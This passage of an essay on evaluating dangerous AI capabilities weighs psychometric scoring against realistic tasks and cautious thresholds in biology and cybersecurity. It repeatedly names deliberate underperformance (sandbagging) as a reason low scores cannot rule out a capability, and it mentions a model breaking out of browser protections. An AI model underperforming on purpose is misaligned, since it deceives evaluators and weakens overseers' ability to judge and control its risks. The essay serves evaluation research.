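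Deliberate underperformance makes low scores less trustworthy, because a model may fail a task it could do. High scores remain largely trustworthy, since a model can't pass a task that is beyond its ability. Underperformance is therefore most dangerous when an evaluator relies on failure to rule out a capability.

### Whether the doubt favours current tests

Psychometric scores have no proven link to harm, but rejecting them for that reason would also mean rejecting much of current practice, including purpose-built tasks and expert judgement. OpenAI's protein cut-off and Anthropic's DNA test have no proven link to harm either, and experts misjudged the laboratory trial.

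Purpose-built tasks could still have an advantage if they are realistic enough to need little proof of their relevance, as they sometimes are in cybersecurity. When GPT-6 Astra broke out of a browser's protections, it carried out the kind of attack the threshold describes. Correlations with other benchmarks could add little to that evidence, although evaluators still have to generalise from two targets to many. In biology, a realistic task would be making a weapon, so every ethical test is a substitute, and the trial showed how far a substitute can be from the next step.

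Realism depends on the tasks, however, and evaluators can analyse realistic tasks with any statistics they like. An evaluation that fits a simple statistical model to the results of long attacks is just as realistic as one that counts the successful attacks. The main risk is that using psychometric methods could change which tasks evaluators choose. These methods work best with hundreds of short items that a computer can score, so a team that wanted good statistics might replace its few realistic tasks with a large question bank, which would reduce the score's margin of error but make it less relevant.

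Current tests may also have an advantage when used with cautious thresholds. A test can rule out danger without predicting harm, provided that anyone who could cause the harm would also pass the test. As METR explains, developers could use biology benchmarks this way while models did worse than experts. They lost that option when models overtook the experts in early 2025. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the model Beam a score of 52% on the virology test, compared with an expert reference of 21.1%, yet Beam only tied for third among 13 models. A threshold at the expert average no longer separates the leading models from one another.

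Once models score above the threshold, caution means adding safeguards without proof of danger. That can be reasonable when a missed danger could kill many people and a false alarm mostly costs money and blocks some legitimate research. But an evaluator can be just as cautious with an IRT scale, by setting a low cut-off or requiring a high probability that the model is below it. Under either approach, a low score would be unreliable if the model deliberately underperformed.

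Psychometric methods risk making a test result sound like a measurement of danger when it may not be one. A reported 12% chance that a model is above a cut-off sounds like such a measurement even if nobody has compared the test's results with anything outside the test. OpenAI's statement that it treats a model as High as a precaution avoids this risk because, although it is less precise, readers can see that it is a judgement.

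The doubt about validity is therefore little reason for biology evaluators to prefer a count of passes to a fitted scale when both come from the same questions. Because of the same doubt, cybersecurity evaluators have good reason to keep realistic attacks as their main evidence, whichever statistics they use.
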